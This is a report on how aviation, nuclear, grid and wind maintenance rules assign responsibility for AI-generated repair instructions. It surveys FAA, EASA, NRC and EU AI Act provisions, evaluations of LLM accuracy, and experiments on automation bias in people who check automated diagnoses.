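An exact quotation can still come from the wrong document. A US airline has to follow its own manual. If its engineers have changed the manufacturer's procedure, a system loaded with the manufacturer's edition would quote a method the airline no longer uses. European workshops can make a similar mistake when they overhaul a component that has its own maintenance data, because EASA does not let them use the engine or aircraft data instead.

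If the AI system rewords the steps, the answer is less clear. The US rule requires the technician to use the manual's methods but does not prescribe their wording, so a faithful summary seems permissible. But if the summary leaves out a step and the technician does too, the technician has departed from the manual. An airline that puts the summary on its job cards must follow its own procedures for changes, because the FAA counts a revised work instruction as a change.

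The British duty to copy data accurately looks stricter. A shortened work card might satisfy it if the card kept every action, value and warning, but an inspector could reasonably object that a paraphrase is not a copy. The AI-generated antenna instructions would fail on either reading because they left out the master switch and changed the order of the steps.

The company may not know that the instructions have been reworded. Its official work card may refer only to the manual, while the technician follows a generated summary on a tablet. The paperwork would then look correct under both sets of rules. The "black books" that technicians keep raise the same problem, since the company does not control what is in them.

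Suppose the AI system adds a test to tell the left sensor's wiring from the right. The test could be valuable, given the A320 accident. At a US airline, engineers would have to analyse and document the change, classify it as major or minor, and put it in the airline's manual. They would probably classify the test as minor, so it would not need prior FAA approval. If the AI system instead designed a patch for a ten-inch tear in load-bearing skin, the airline would need approved data.

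A mechanic in a small US workshop cannot rely on an airline's manual. The mechanic would need some other reason to regard the extra test as acceptable to the FAA before using it in place of the manufacturer's, such as an advisory circular that describes it. An LLM's inference would not be enough. FAA guidance specific to AI could add conditions, but an advisory circular could not remove the need for approved data, because the regulations require it.

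Under the British text, the staff proposing the test would have to demonstrate it, and the organisation would have to inform the manual's author. The test does not clearly fit any of the three permitted circumstances, because it makes the job longer and needs no alternative tool. The organisation could argue that the existing steps fail to achieve their purpose. Otherwise, it could report the manual as incomplete and ask the author to add the test. It could not use this power for the patch, because the patch is a repair design.

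### EASA's levels of AI

EASA classifies AI systems into four levels, based on how the system and its human user share the work. It set out these levels in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation regulators (EASA, 2026). The maintenance examples in the table are invented.

| Level | What the AI system does | Maintenance example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without direct contact with a user or any link to a decision | Sorts old fault reports into an archive |
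| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | Shows a technician a quoted, reworded or additional step |
| 2 | Takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight | Issues work cards while a planner monitors them |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Diagnoses the fault and issues the work card alone |

All three versions of the anti-skid instruction belong at Level 1 as long as a technician or planner decides whether to use them. This placement is an inference, because EASA's descriptions do not mention repair instructions. Level 1 covers both a quotation, which mainly helps the technician gather information, and an added step, which affects the decision itself.

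An AI system's level depends on how much authority it has, whereas the maintenance rules depend on whether the content departs from permitted data. A Level 1 assistant that suggests a wrong torque could therefore cause more harm than a Level 2 system that automatically issues unaltered manual pages. To find out who must approve an instruction, a company will learn more by comparing it with the manual than by checking the system's level.

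Level 1 also assumes that a person really makes the decision. If a planner signs every card without reading it, the system has in practice much the same authority as one at Level 2. EASA accepts that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and wants people to have a workable role, with training, clear responsibility and a way to override the system. It suggests that regulators ask applicants whether this role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions.

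### EASA's proposed rules

EASA published Issue 2 of its concept paper on AI in March 2024. It gave guidance for Levels 1 and 2, which EASA planned to turn into rules later. EASA (2026) released the proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. The proposal adds Level 3, in which the human user may be remote or absent. It also covers more AI techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. EASA does not mention LLMs in its announcement, although it put them on the agenda of a conference in September.

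On 10 November 2025, EASA published the first draft rules for comment in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include human oversight under Article 14. The specifications are general and meant to serve several areas of aviation.

Repair companies will probably learn more from EASA's second proposal, which is meant to build the general framework into the rules for each area. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) and *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* (Avionics and Testing Innovations) reported that EASA planned it for 2026. EASA's work plan, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists the regulation that contains Part-145 among those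 the agency intends to amend, and maintenance organisations among the parties affected.

The second proposal had probably not appeared by early September 2026. EASA's list of its recent AI work in the conference paper included NPA 2025-07 and Issue 03 but no second NPA, though the list may have been incomplete. EASA could still publish the proposal before the end of 2026. Until the agency changes Part-145, companies have to apply the existing rules on data, modification and release to AI-generated instructions.

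### When a tool would need qualification

For repair companies, the most practical part of the conference paper covers tool qualification, the formal evidence that people can trust a software tool for a stated use without checking every output. EASA proposes a risk-based test for deciding which AI tools need it. A tool may not need qualification if someone verifies its outputs fully and independently. If nobody checks the outputs in this way and people use them for work that affects safety, EASA expects qualification, and the higher the risk, the more demanding it should be.

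An AI tool that drafts work cards might not need qualification if engineers compare every card with the manual, line by line, before they issue it. A tool would need qualification if technicians follow its answers on a tablet and open the manual only when something looks odd. Ha and Islam's tool-suggestion system falls between these cases because its stored wrench table needs to be checked only once, but its written procedures need to be checked every time.

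EASA does not define "fully" or "independently" in the paper. A technician who opens only the cited page has not verified the answer fully, and the check also depends on the tool's choice of page. Looking up the task in the manual's index would be more independent. EASA also does not say whether the technician who requested the steps may verify them.

Under Part-145, EASA expects a maintenance organisation to have a procedure for controlling subcontracted work that it cannot fully inspect on receipt. A software supplier is not a maintenance subcontractor in this sense, but in both cases a company that cannot check the result needs more evidence about how the supplier or subcontractor produced it.

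Developers would struggle to qualify a maintenance assistant on the evidence they have published. Ha and colleagues tested the Cessna 172 system on only one edition of one manual, and it still missed some of the right pages. EASA gives no maximum error rate in its paper, but the evidence it expects includes configuration control and performance monitoring. A supplier that replaced the LLM would therefore probably have to show that the earlier results still held.

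EASA offered the paper as a contribution to international discussion, so its approach to qualification is not yet a legal requirement. If it becomes one, companies will have to pay either for people to check every output or for evidence about the tool and further tests after updates.

### Where regulators and industry stand

EASA and the FAA both let organisations choose their methods, within limits. EASA supports AI that improves safety or efficiency, but it does not accept lower safety expectations and wants evidence in proportion to the risk. According to the FAA, airlines do not share their responsibility for airworthiness with manufacturers. An airline that adopts AI-generated instructions would likewise be responsible for them.

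The International Federation of Airworthiness predicted in *EASA Artificial Intelligence concept paper (proposed Issue 2) open for consultation* that first-level AI assistance systems would "surely find application in maintenance as well as design". The comment does not address who should be responsible for a wrong instruction.

The rules suggest what manufacturers, repair stations and mechanics' unions each have at stake, though their stated views may differ. A manufacturer receives reports about errors in its manuals, so if another firm's AI system rewords those manuals, the manufacturer may have to investigate mistakes it did not make. It therefore has a reason to prefer tools it supplies or controls.

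A repair station gains most directly from faster searches and planning, but it releases the work under its own approval. Its many customers have different instructions, so it has a strong interest in knowing which documents a tool used. Mechanics may welcome a better search tool for manuals they find hard to use, but their unions would have reason to resist an employer that expected mechanics to follow generated steps without time to read the source.

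### Signing for text that nobody can fully check

The existing rules can leave a signer responsible for an AI-generated instruction that the signer has no realistic way to check. Some errors are not visible in the instruction's text, and can be found only if someone reads the source beyond the cited line. A signer who lacks the time to do this still signs for the work, and many US records also include the signer's certificate number. The software supplier has no duty under the maintenance rules. Courts might hold the supplier liable for damages under other laws, but that would not restore a mechanic's certificate that a regulator had suspended.

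People who sign for maintenance work have always relied on work they could not check. According to the FAA, aircraft manufacturers normally keep the drawings and engineering data behind their instructions to themselves. The manuals typically give the steps for a repair but not the analysis showing that it meets airworthiness standards. A mechanic who tightens a bolt to 160 inch-pounds cannot recalculate that limit. If it were unfair to hold people responsible for anything they could not verify, it would also be unfair to ask them to sign for work done from an ordinary manual.

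US rules require the holder of the design approval, usually the manufacturer, to prepare maintenance instructions and make them available. When a European maintenance organisation finds an error in a manual, it notifies the author, who can correct it for every user. But if an LLM misquotes a correct page, the manufacturer has nothing to correct. The software supplier may fix its system, but the maintenance rules do not require it to do so or to warn other customers. The system may also word its next answer differently, which makes the error harder to reproduce.

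Instructions can be wrong even when their author is accountable, as the FAA inspector's account at the 2012 workshop suggests. But signers still have a reason to trust a manufacturer's manual, because the manufacturer knows the design, has a duty to provide instructions and can correct mistakes for everyone.

If engineers at an airline or maintenance company check an AI-drafted job card and adopt it through the usual procedure, the company takes responsibility for it as it would for any other card. Technicians then have the same grounds for relying on it, and they can report errors to the engineers.

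The objection is much stronger when an AI assistant writes the steps at the aircraft, because no engineer has adopted them and the technician has to judge them alone. Under EASA's proposal, the tool would need qualification if nobody fully and independently verified its output. Whoever supplied the evidence for qualification would take over part of the technician's burden. EASA has not yet settled who would be responsible if a qualified tool produced a wrong step and a technician followed it.

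## Who is responsible in nuclear, grid and wind maintenance

The company that holds a US nuclear plant's licence is responsible if an AI system puts a wrong step into a repair instruction. The company may hire contractors to run its quality assurance programme, but it remains responsible for that programme under Appendix B of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*. US rules for grids and wind farms specify much less about who writes or approves repair instructions. Workers there depend more on their employer's procedures for cutting off energy and on the manufacturer's manual.

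### Where an AI draft meets a reviewer

Appendix B's 18 quality assurance criteria cover the maintenance and repair of safety-related equipment. Suppose the leaking valve from the earlier nuclear job is safety-related, and an LLM drafts the instructions for replacing the packing that seals its stem.

Mechanics must follow documented instructions, procedures or drawings that suit the job. The documents must also state how to tell whether important work has succeeded, for example by giving the maximum leakage allowed from the valve after the repair. Authorised staff must review the documents for adequacy and approve them before release. Only the planner who requested the draft can reject it before they do. A mechanic could not repair the valve using steps generated on a tablet, even correct ones, because nobody would have approved them.

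Appendix B does not require the reviewer to be someone other than the author, although it does require people other than the original designers to check a design and people other than the mechanics to inspect their work. A planner who had an LLM write the package and then reviewed it alone might therefore comply, unless the plant's own procedures called for a second reader. Having chosen the question, and perhaps the documents the LLM received, would weaken the planner's claim to be independent of the LLM.

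The approval rule also applies to changes. If mechanics find that a step does not work and an LLM suggests another, the organisations that approved the original step must approve the new one, unless the plant has designated a different reviewer.

As in aviation, inspectors compare the work with the instructions, so they could pass a packing nut that a mechanic had tightened to a wrong value in those instructions. An AI draft can also remove an inspection by leaving out a mandatory hold point, which the plant's documents must mark. If the hold point for checking the valve for debris is missing, the mechanics have no written reason to stop and may close the valve before an inspector arrives. A reviewer has a fair chance of noticing the omission by comparing the draft with the last package for the same valve, but may miss it by only reading the draft for sense.

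If a wrong instruction causes a significant problem, the plant must find the cause and keep the problem from recurring, not just correct that one package. The plant would need to know whether the LLM had misread a current drawing or received an outdated one, which is hard to determine if nobody kept the prompt and the source pages.

The supplier of the AI system has somewhat more at stake than in aviation. A plant must control the quality of the services it buys, for instance by evaluating the supplier and obtaining evidence of quality. Appendix B does not mention AI, so it is unclear whether an LLM subscription counts as such a service, though there is a strong case that it does if the LLM's drafts go into safety-related packages. The regulations also warn suppliers that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, may take action against them individually for deliberate misconduct.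 A supplier might face such action for knowingly concealing failed tests, but probably not for an unintended error in its LLM's output.

### When the NRC must approve a change first

Some changes to a nuclear plant's equipment or procedures need a licence amendment before they are made, as well as the plant's own approval. Section 50.59 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Changes, tests, and experiments*, determines which ones.

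The section covers procedures that contain information from the final safety analysis report, which describes the plant's design and analyses possible accidents. For the section to apply, the change must also affect a design function, the way staff perform or control that function, or the evaluation showing that it will work. Replacing the valve's packing by the usual method would rarely qualify. But a change might qualify if an AI draft included a step for operators to leave the valve closed after the repair and open it by hand in an emergency, because the analysis in the safety report might be based on a faster response.

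The plant then applies eight tests. It needs an amendment if the change would do any of the following:

- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already analysed, or in its consequences
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of a malfunction of important equipment, or in its consequences
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result
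- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material
- depart from an approved method of safety analysis

(The first three items each combine two tests.) A change to the technical specifications (the operating limits attached to the licence) also needs a licence amendment. If the plant concludes that a change needs no amendment, it must write down its reasons. It sends the NRC a summary of these changes at least every two years, so the regulator may not learn of a change until long after the work is done.

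A repair instruction can pass these tests and still be wrong. NRC (1997) described section 50.59 as a threshold for prior approval, not a test of safety, and it still serves that purpose after the agency rewrote it in 1999. The process also starts only when someone proposes a change. If an LLM alters a value while rewording a procedure, nobody will ask whether the change needs approval unless a reviewer notices it.

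Vendors now offer to automate this decision as well. In *Automating 50.59s with AI (and some other Engineering tasks too)*, Fox describes the approach of Nuclearn, which he co-founded. The company says its software is used at more than 65 reactors. Fox divides the work into deciding whether section 50.59 applies, screening the change, and evaluating it fully. For each full evaluation, he counts about ten screenings and a hundred decisions on whether the section applies.

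Fox had Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, screen a missed test of turbine valves. The model listed four screening questions, but Fox says the industry guide has only two. All four dealt with matters that section 50.59 covers, so a reviewer who knew the regulation but not the guide could easily have accepted them. Nuclearn's own system splits the first stage into more than 80 LLM requests. Fox considers the first two stages ready for use, but for full evaluations he offers AI mainly as a research aid because it is hard to make it as rigorous as an engineer. He gives no error rates for any stage.

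### LLMs and technical specifications

Idaho National Laboratory has published more detailed results in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications* (Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues, 2025). The study tested whether LLMs could understand a plant's licensing documents and draft licence amendment requests for power uprates, which raise the output a reactor may produce. Writing repair steps is a different task, but it also requires the LLM to find plant-specific facts in thousands of pages and reproduce them exactly.

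For the main test of understanding, one LLM extracted 450 facts from the Farley plant's uprate request and turned them into questions. Other LLMs answered them, and a separate one graded each answer from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched the original fact.

| LLM | No retrieval | Retrieval by word matching | Retrieval by nuclear-specific embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AiVA, the laboratory's system based on GPT-4o | 58.7 | 52.7 | 46.3 |
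| Phi-3.5, with further training on NRC documents | 49.4 | 49.8 | 43.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.9 | 43.9 | 41.3 |

Just repeating the question scored 5. Retrieval helped the weakest model but lowered the strongest model's score, perhaps because it supplied irrelevant pages. In a separate comparison, newer and larger models did much better, with up to 100 per cent accuracy. However, these models typically took eight minutes per question, and Mapes and colleagues found that a slight change to the prompt could produce wrong answers.

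The researchers also traced four kinds of failure in the retrieval system. In one case, it found the wrong document and answered "I don't know", which would delay a user but do no harm. In another, it cited a table that did not contain the value, because the plant's own document made the same mistake. It also answered from its training when the retrieved text was irrelevant. In the fourth, it expanded MSLB, which stands for "main steam-line break", as "Minor Stationary Leak", but still correctly answered that the containment spray system lowers the pressure.

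The drafts contained more worrying errors. One section stated that updated loads were within their limits, but nobody had calculated them. It also gave a coolant temperature as 554.2°F instead of 541.1°F. When the researchers added pages from Farley's documents, the LLM still gave a wrong temperature and cited the wrong edition of an engineering code. In a work package, an invented statement that someone had inspected a part could be particularly harmful, because a reviewer might treat it as a record and skip the inspection.

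Showing the LLMs matching sections from earlier requests made the drafts more like the real request. AiVA's average similarity score rose from 0.26 to 0.39, on a scale that generally runs from 0 to 1. But, as with the Cessna answers, similarity is a poor measure of accuracy. When asked for a section of Farley's request, the Phi-3.5 model with further training essentially copied the section from another plant, Catawba, and added a note saying so. Mapes and colleagues concluded that a person would have to verify the drafts before a plant could use them.

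### What the nuclear regulators have said

In October 2024, the NRC published a study it had commissioned from the Southwest Research Institute on how well its rules fit AI. The institute identified potential gaps in 71 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the NRC's rules. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the study sorted the gaps into eight groups. The largest group concerned guides that assume people carry out periodic testing, monitoring and reporting.

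An LLM could follow radiation rules, recommend protective measures and write reports, but the guides imply that only certified professionals may perform certain tasks, a restriction based on NRC requirements. On the valve job, an LLM might therefore draft the radiation precautions, but a plant could not use it to replace a certified person where the rules require one.

On training, the institute asked but did not answer whether programmes should cover only the controls that people still operate, and whether AI systems need a switch that hands control back to an operator. These questions matter for maintenance too, because a planner who only reviews drafts may gradually lose the skill to write a package or notice what is missing from one.

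The study found that most regulations require an action without specifying that a human must perform it. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), an NRC data scientist similarly called the rules "fairly flexible". But Appendix B refers to approval by "authorized personnel" and inspection by other "individuals", which is hard to read as permission for one AI system to approve another's draft.

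An NRC working group took up the study's findings. Dennis (2025) presented the group's recommendations on guidance at a public workshop in September 2025 (*AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*), and the NRC said it would develop its regulatory framework further over the following year. The agency amended Appendix B in March 2026, but the new text does not mention AI, and section 50.59 did not mention it either as of July. A Fierce Network opinion article, *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*, criticises the NRC for having no AI-specific regulations. "Unregulated" is an exaggeration because the general rules still apply, but plants have little official guidance on how thoroughly to check an AI draft.

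*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), offers the most relevant advice. It is explicitly neither a requirement nor guidance, and approval by one regulator does not bind the others. EASA's levels depend on how people and the AI system share the work, whereas the nuclear regulators also consider how serious a failure would be.

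| | More human involvement | More AI autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety or security | Region one | Region two |
| Failure could significantly affect safety or security | Region three | Region four |

The regulators CNSC, ONR and NRC classify AI that helps maintain safety systems as region three. People can check its output before acting on it, but an error they miss could be serious, so the regulators call for a robust process to verify any output. In region four, people may be unable to check the output within a reasonable time.

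An AI system that drafts work packages could in effect move from region three to region four without any change to its software. If it produces drafts faster than reviewers can read them properly, checking remains possible in theory but stops in practice. A plant could cause this by cutting its planning staff because of the expected savings.

The paper also warns that using the same AI system at several reactors could cause the same failure at all of them. A human planner who misunderstands a valve usually affects one plant, while a fault in a shared drafting tool could put the same wrong step in instructions across a fleet. Even a tool for less critical equipment can affect safety indirectly. If it wrongly recommended less maintenance on a turbine, the turbine might shut down more often and place extra demands on the reactor's protection systems.

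The industry promises that people will stay in charge. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *How Applied AI is Extending Nuclear Plant Operations and Capacity* (2026) states that AI flags and summarises while qualified engineers, inspectors and operators make the final decisions. This design principle agrees with the regulators' advice, but the article does not measure how closely anyone reads the summaries.

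### Isolating energy on grids and wind farms

A crew repairing a circuit breaker or wind turbine also follows written procedures, but US federal rules focus more on protecting the workers than on the quality of the repair. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has a general standard for locking and tagging out machinery, 29 CFR 1910.147. A separate standard, 29 CFR 1910.269, covers electricity generation, transmission and distribution, and normally applies to utility equipment and to wind turbines that supply the grid.

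For work on generating equipment, the employer must document how workers shut down the machine, isolate it from every energy source, apply locks or tags, and verify that no hazardous energy remains. In a wind turbine, hazardous energy can come from the rotor and hydraulic pressure as well as electricity. At least once a year, an authorised worker other than those using the procedure must inspect how they apply it.

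Before work on a power line begins, the employee in charge of the crew asks the system operator to disconnect it. Once the operator has opened and tagged the switches, the crew tests for voltage and installs protective grounds, which connect the line to earth. When the work is finished, the employee in charge makes sure everyone is clear and the grounds are off before releasing the line.

The voltage test can expose a wrong AI-generated instruction because it checks the equipment itself. If the instruction lists the wrong breaker, a technician who tests the right conductor will find it still live. An AI assistant should therefore direct technicians to the employer's approved isolation procedure instead of writing its own, which might omit the test.

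Isolation protects the technician but does not show that the repair is right. A technician could lock out a wind turbine correctly and still tighten its blade bolts to the wrong value. The right value normally comes from the manufacturer's manual, which service contracts and warranties may require technicians to follow. US federal law does not require wind technicians to be licensed or their work to be certified before a turbine returns to service, as it does for aircraft maintenance. Whether anyone checks the bolts afterwards therefore depends mostly on the owner, the service company and their contract.

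This gives small operators considerable freedom to try an AI assistant. They do not need a regulator's approval for each reworded step, but they may have no engineering department to review the new wording. The employer remains responsible for a safe workplace, and a supplier's disclaimer would not change that.

### When the EU AI Act would require oversight

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those intended as safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply. As adopted, the Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. For infrastructure, its introductory text narrows this to systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's health and safety, such as those that monitor water pressure.

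A maintenance assistant may or may not meet this definition. The following cases are invented, and a regulator or court might judge them differently.

| What the assistant does | Probably a safety component of electricity supply? |
|---|---|
| Finds the manual page for changing a wind turbine's gearbox oil | No, because it only locates information |
| Drafts repair steps for a grid protection relay, which an engineer checks against the manual | Unclear, because an error could disable protection but the engineer stands in between |
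| Confirms that a substation is isolated before a crew may start work | Yes, because it directly protects the crew |

The supplier's stated purpose matters, but a utility that uses the assistant for something else cannot rely on that statement. A company that turns a general document assistant into a high-risk system by changing its purpose can take on a provider's legal duties. The Act also exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks and pose no significant risk. A supplier might claim this exemption for a drafting tool, but the claim would be weak if technicians usually followed the draft as written.

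Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Under a separate article, the company using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

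For a relay repair, this would mean that an engineer could reject the draft and was trained to know when to. A warning about automation bias on every screen might help a supplier argue that it had met part of Article 14. But the Act sets no minimum share of errors the engineer must catch, so a company could document its oversight carefully and still not know whether it works.

None of these high-risk duties apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

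### Who does what

The nuclear column below describes safety-related work in the United States. The grid and wind columns show common arrangements, which vary between companies.

| | Nuclear plant | Grid | Wind farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes | Planner, often from an earlier package | Utility engineers or equipment manufacturer | Turbine manufacturer, sometimes with the service company's job sheets |
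| Approves | Authorised plant staff, and the NRC first if section 50.59 requires it | Utility, under its own procedures | Owner or service company, under its own procedures |
| Performs | Plant mechanics or contractors | Utility or contract crew | Technicians of the manufacturer, owner or service company |
| Inspects | Someone who did not do the work | Supervisor or test engineer, if the utility requires it | Second technician or owner's inspector, if the contract requires it |
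| Signs | Mechanics for steps, inspectors at hold points, and licensed operators to accept the equipment | Employee in charge, who releases the equipment to the system operator | Lead technician, who returns the turbine to its operator |

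## Why people accept wrong advice from automated aids

A person who must approve every AI-generated instruction can still approve wrong ones. Psychologists studied this problem in aviation and process control long before LLMs existed, using aids that diagnose faults or recommend actions. A good aid usually reduces mistakes overall, but it also causes some that people would not have made alone.

### The cost of checking

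People accept wrong advice partly because checking it takes time and effort. Suppose a proper check of the fuel pump answer takes six minutes. If one answer in 20 is wrong, the technician spends two hours on checks for every wrong answer that comes up. If the developer improves the system until one answer in 100 is wrong, that rises to ten hours. By then almost every check has confirmed the tablet's answer, so the next one looks like wasted time.

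Put simply, a check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal it, L is the harm avoided and c is the verification cost. A better aid lowers p, and a manual page that has lost its effectivity line lowers d. For a critical bolt, L is so large that the airline and its passengers nearly always gain from the check. But the technician pays c on every job, often with a departure time approaching, while the bolt may not fail until months later on someone else's shift.

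Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe how reduced checking can reinforce itself. Each correct answer raises the user's trust, and the user checks a little less. If nothing bad follows, which is likely when the aid is good, the user learns that less checking is fine. A failure lowers trust and leads to more checking, and the researchers expected one failure to have a much stronger effect than one success.

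### Complacency and automation bias

Researchers use two overlapping terms for overreliance on automation. Complacency means monitoring an automated process too little, as when a planner who is supposed to watch a stream of AI-drafted work packages stops opening them. Automation bias means relying too much on automated advice when making a decision, and it can lead to two kinds of error. A technician who tightens a bolt to a wrong value from the tablet makes a commission error. A planner who doesn't notice that a hold point is missing from an AI-drafted package, because nothing on the screen flagged it, makes an omission error.

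In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies of automation complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two have much in common. Complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. They attribute most automation bias to diverted attention too, and say that the amount diverted depends on the person, the situation and the aid. A technician who follows a generated torque value without opening the manual has in effect stopped monitoring the aid.

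Automation bias can also affect how technicians judge conflicting information. A technician may see that the manual and the tablet disagree and decide to believe the tablet. Making the manual easier to open would help technicians who never check it, but it wouldn't prevent this mistake.

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that "complacency" is often too convenient an explanation for these errors. They say the errors may come from the complicated ways people decide under uncertainty, and that how people use an aid varies from one decision to the next, depending on the case, their skill and the software's design. This matters for accident investigations because an investigator who finds that a mechanic was complacent will probably recommend more vigilance, when a different screen design might have helped more.

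### A wrong diagnosis in a simulated control room

To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know what people looked at before accepting the advice. Manzey and colleagues recorded this in two experiments with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, a task designed to resemble the work of a control room operator in a process plant.

The system ran by itself until one of nine faults occurred, such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor. An alarm came on, and participants had to identify the fault and send the right repair order. The repair took 60 seconds, during which they kept the system stable by hand. Meanwhile, they had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

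The first experiment had 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. They trained for 4.5 hours and passed a test on the faults before the experiment, which took place on another day. One group worked without help. The other three used an aid that diagnosed the fault and, depending on the group, did more. The researchers told these students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

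The aid was right about 18 faults in a row, and then it gave a wrong diagnosis.

| What the aid did | Students who got this fault wrong |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no aid) | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosed the fault | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosed the fault and listed the steps | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosed the fault, listed the steps and carried them out once the student confirmed | 5 of 14 |

The results for students without an aid show that the fault was not especially hard. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 ordered the wrong repair. Half of those whose aid listed steps to carry out followed it. This version is the closest of the three to an AI assistant that proposes a diagnosis and writes out the repair. The groups were so small, though, that the differences between the versions could easily be chance.

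When the aid was working properly, its users diagnosed about 100 per cent of faults correctly, compared with 91 per cent for the students working alone, and found the work less demanding. A plant manager who looked only at the ordinary faults would have good reason to buy it.

To measure how students checked the diagnosis, the researchers hid each reading until the student clicked on it, then showed it for ten seconds. They had worked out which readings a person needed to confirm the diagnosis of each fault beyond doubt. The simplest faults required two readings, and others three or four. The hardest required two readings and two interventions in the system to tell apart faults that looked alike. The software logged what each student did between the alarm and the first repair order.

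While the aid was right, the students made 93.5 per cent of the necessary checks on average, and this did not fall over time. They gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, which was sensible. As expected, they made fewer of the necessary checks when checking took more effort, completing 97.6 per cent for the simplest faults and 91.1 per cent for the hardest. Users of the most automated version skipped the most checks on the hard faults, usually the time-consuming interventions.

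The effort of checking can't fully explain why people accept wrong advice. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, only 7 had skipped a necessary check. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and those readings plainly contradicted the aid.

Students who caught the error spent much longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, presumably because something did not fit. Those who missed it went through the readings at their usual pace, and Manzey and colleagues suspected that they were checking out of routine without taking in what was on the screen. Pilots in simulators have similarly looked at the autopilot mode indicator and then acted as if it showed a different mode.

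A technician could look straight at the words "variant A only" and still tighten the bolts to 225 inch-pounds, so a log showing that someone opened the page would not prove that anyone had checked it.

### What an earlier failure changed

The second experiment tested that suspicion, and also whether people become easier to mislead the longer an aid has been right. The researchers recruited 88 more engineering students and gave them all the most automated version of the aid. Half saw it make a mistake at the start, while the others saw no mistake until the end. In both groups, some students had 5 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one and some had 20.

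| Experience with the aid | Followed the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | Followed it after 20 correct ones |
|---|---|---|
| Had never seen it fail | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Had seen it fail at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

About 20 per cent of the students who had not seen the aid fail followed its wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5 per cent of those who had seen it fail once. All of the students had been told that the aid might fail, so the warning was evidently much less effective than seeing a failure.

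The number of correct diagnoses in a row made no clear difference to how many students went wrong. Fewer went wrong after 20 than after 5, though the numbers are small. This fits badly with the idea that people check a little less after each success. Students who had seen no failure said they trusted the aid more as it kept being right, but they did not check significantly less from one block of work to the next. The self-reinforcing loop may take months to develop, and the longest of these sessions included only two hours of work.

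An early failure also affected trust and checking differently. Students who saw the aid make an early mistake trusted it much less. Their trust recovered slowly as the aid got things right, but their checking did not decline. They made 97.4 per cent of the necessary checks throughout, compared with 92.0 per cent for the other students. Surveying technicians about their trust in an AI assistant could therefore mislead a company about how carefully they check it.

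As soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the student had seen. Of the 11 who had followed the wrong diagnosis, 6 had not opened all the necessary readings and 5 had. Four of those 5 could not correctly report what they had looked at. Three said that nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, but the reading they had opened was much lower. Only one student knew that the evidence contradicted the aid and followed the aid anyway, and he could not give a clear reason.

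Poor memory might explain some of these answers, but it is unlikely to be the main cause, because all but 4 of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis could recall the readings. The result supports Parasuraman and Manzey's view that the problem is mostly inattention, although the evidence for looking without seeing is limited to four people here and a difference in timing in the first experiment.

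The type of failure people have experienced also matters. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people use a similar aid. Those who experienced missed alarms during training later made fewer omission errors, but they were just as likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. A technician who has seen an AI assistant fail to find a page may be no warier of a wrong torque value.

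### Counting the errors that people catch

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, and each needs its own measure. Companies find it easiest to collect the share of correct decisions, but that figure doesn't show how often people reject wrong advice, which is the more important measure.

Suppose an AI assistant gives a technician 100 instructions, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong.

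| | Technician accepts | Technician rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction is right | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Instruction is wrong | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The technician makes the correct decision on 92 of the 100 instructions, accepting 88 right ones and rejecting 4 wrong ones. This total is a poor measure of his oversight, because a colleague who accepted every instruction without reading it would be correct on 90. The technician catches only 4 of the 10 errors and carries out the other 6.

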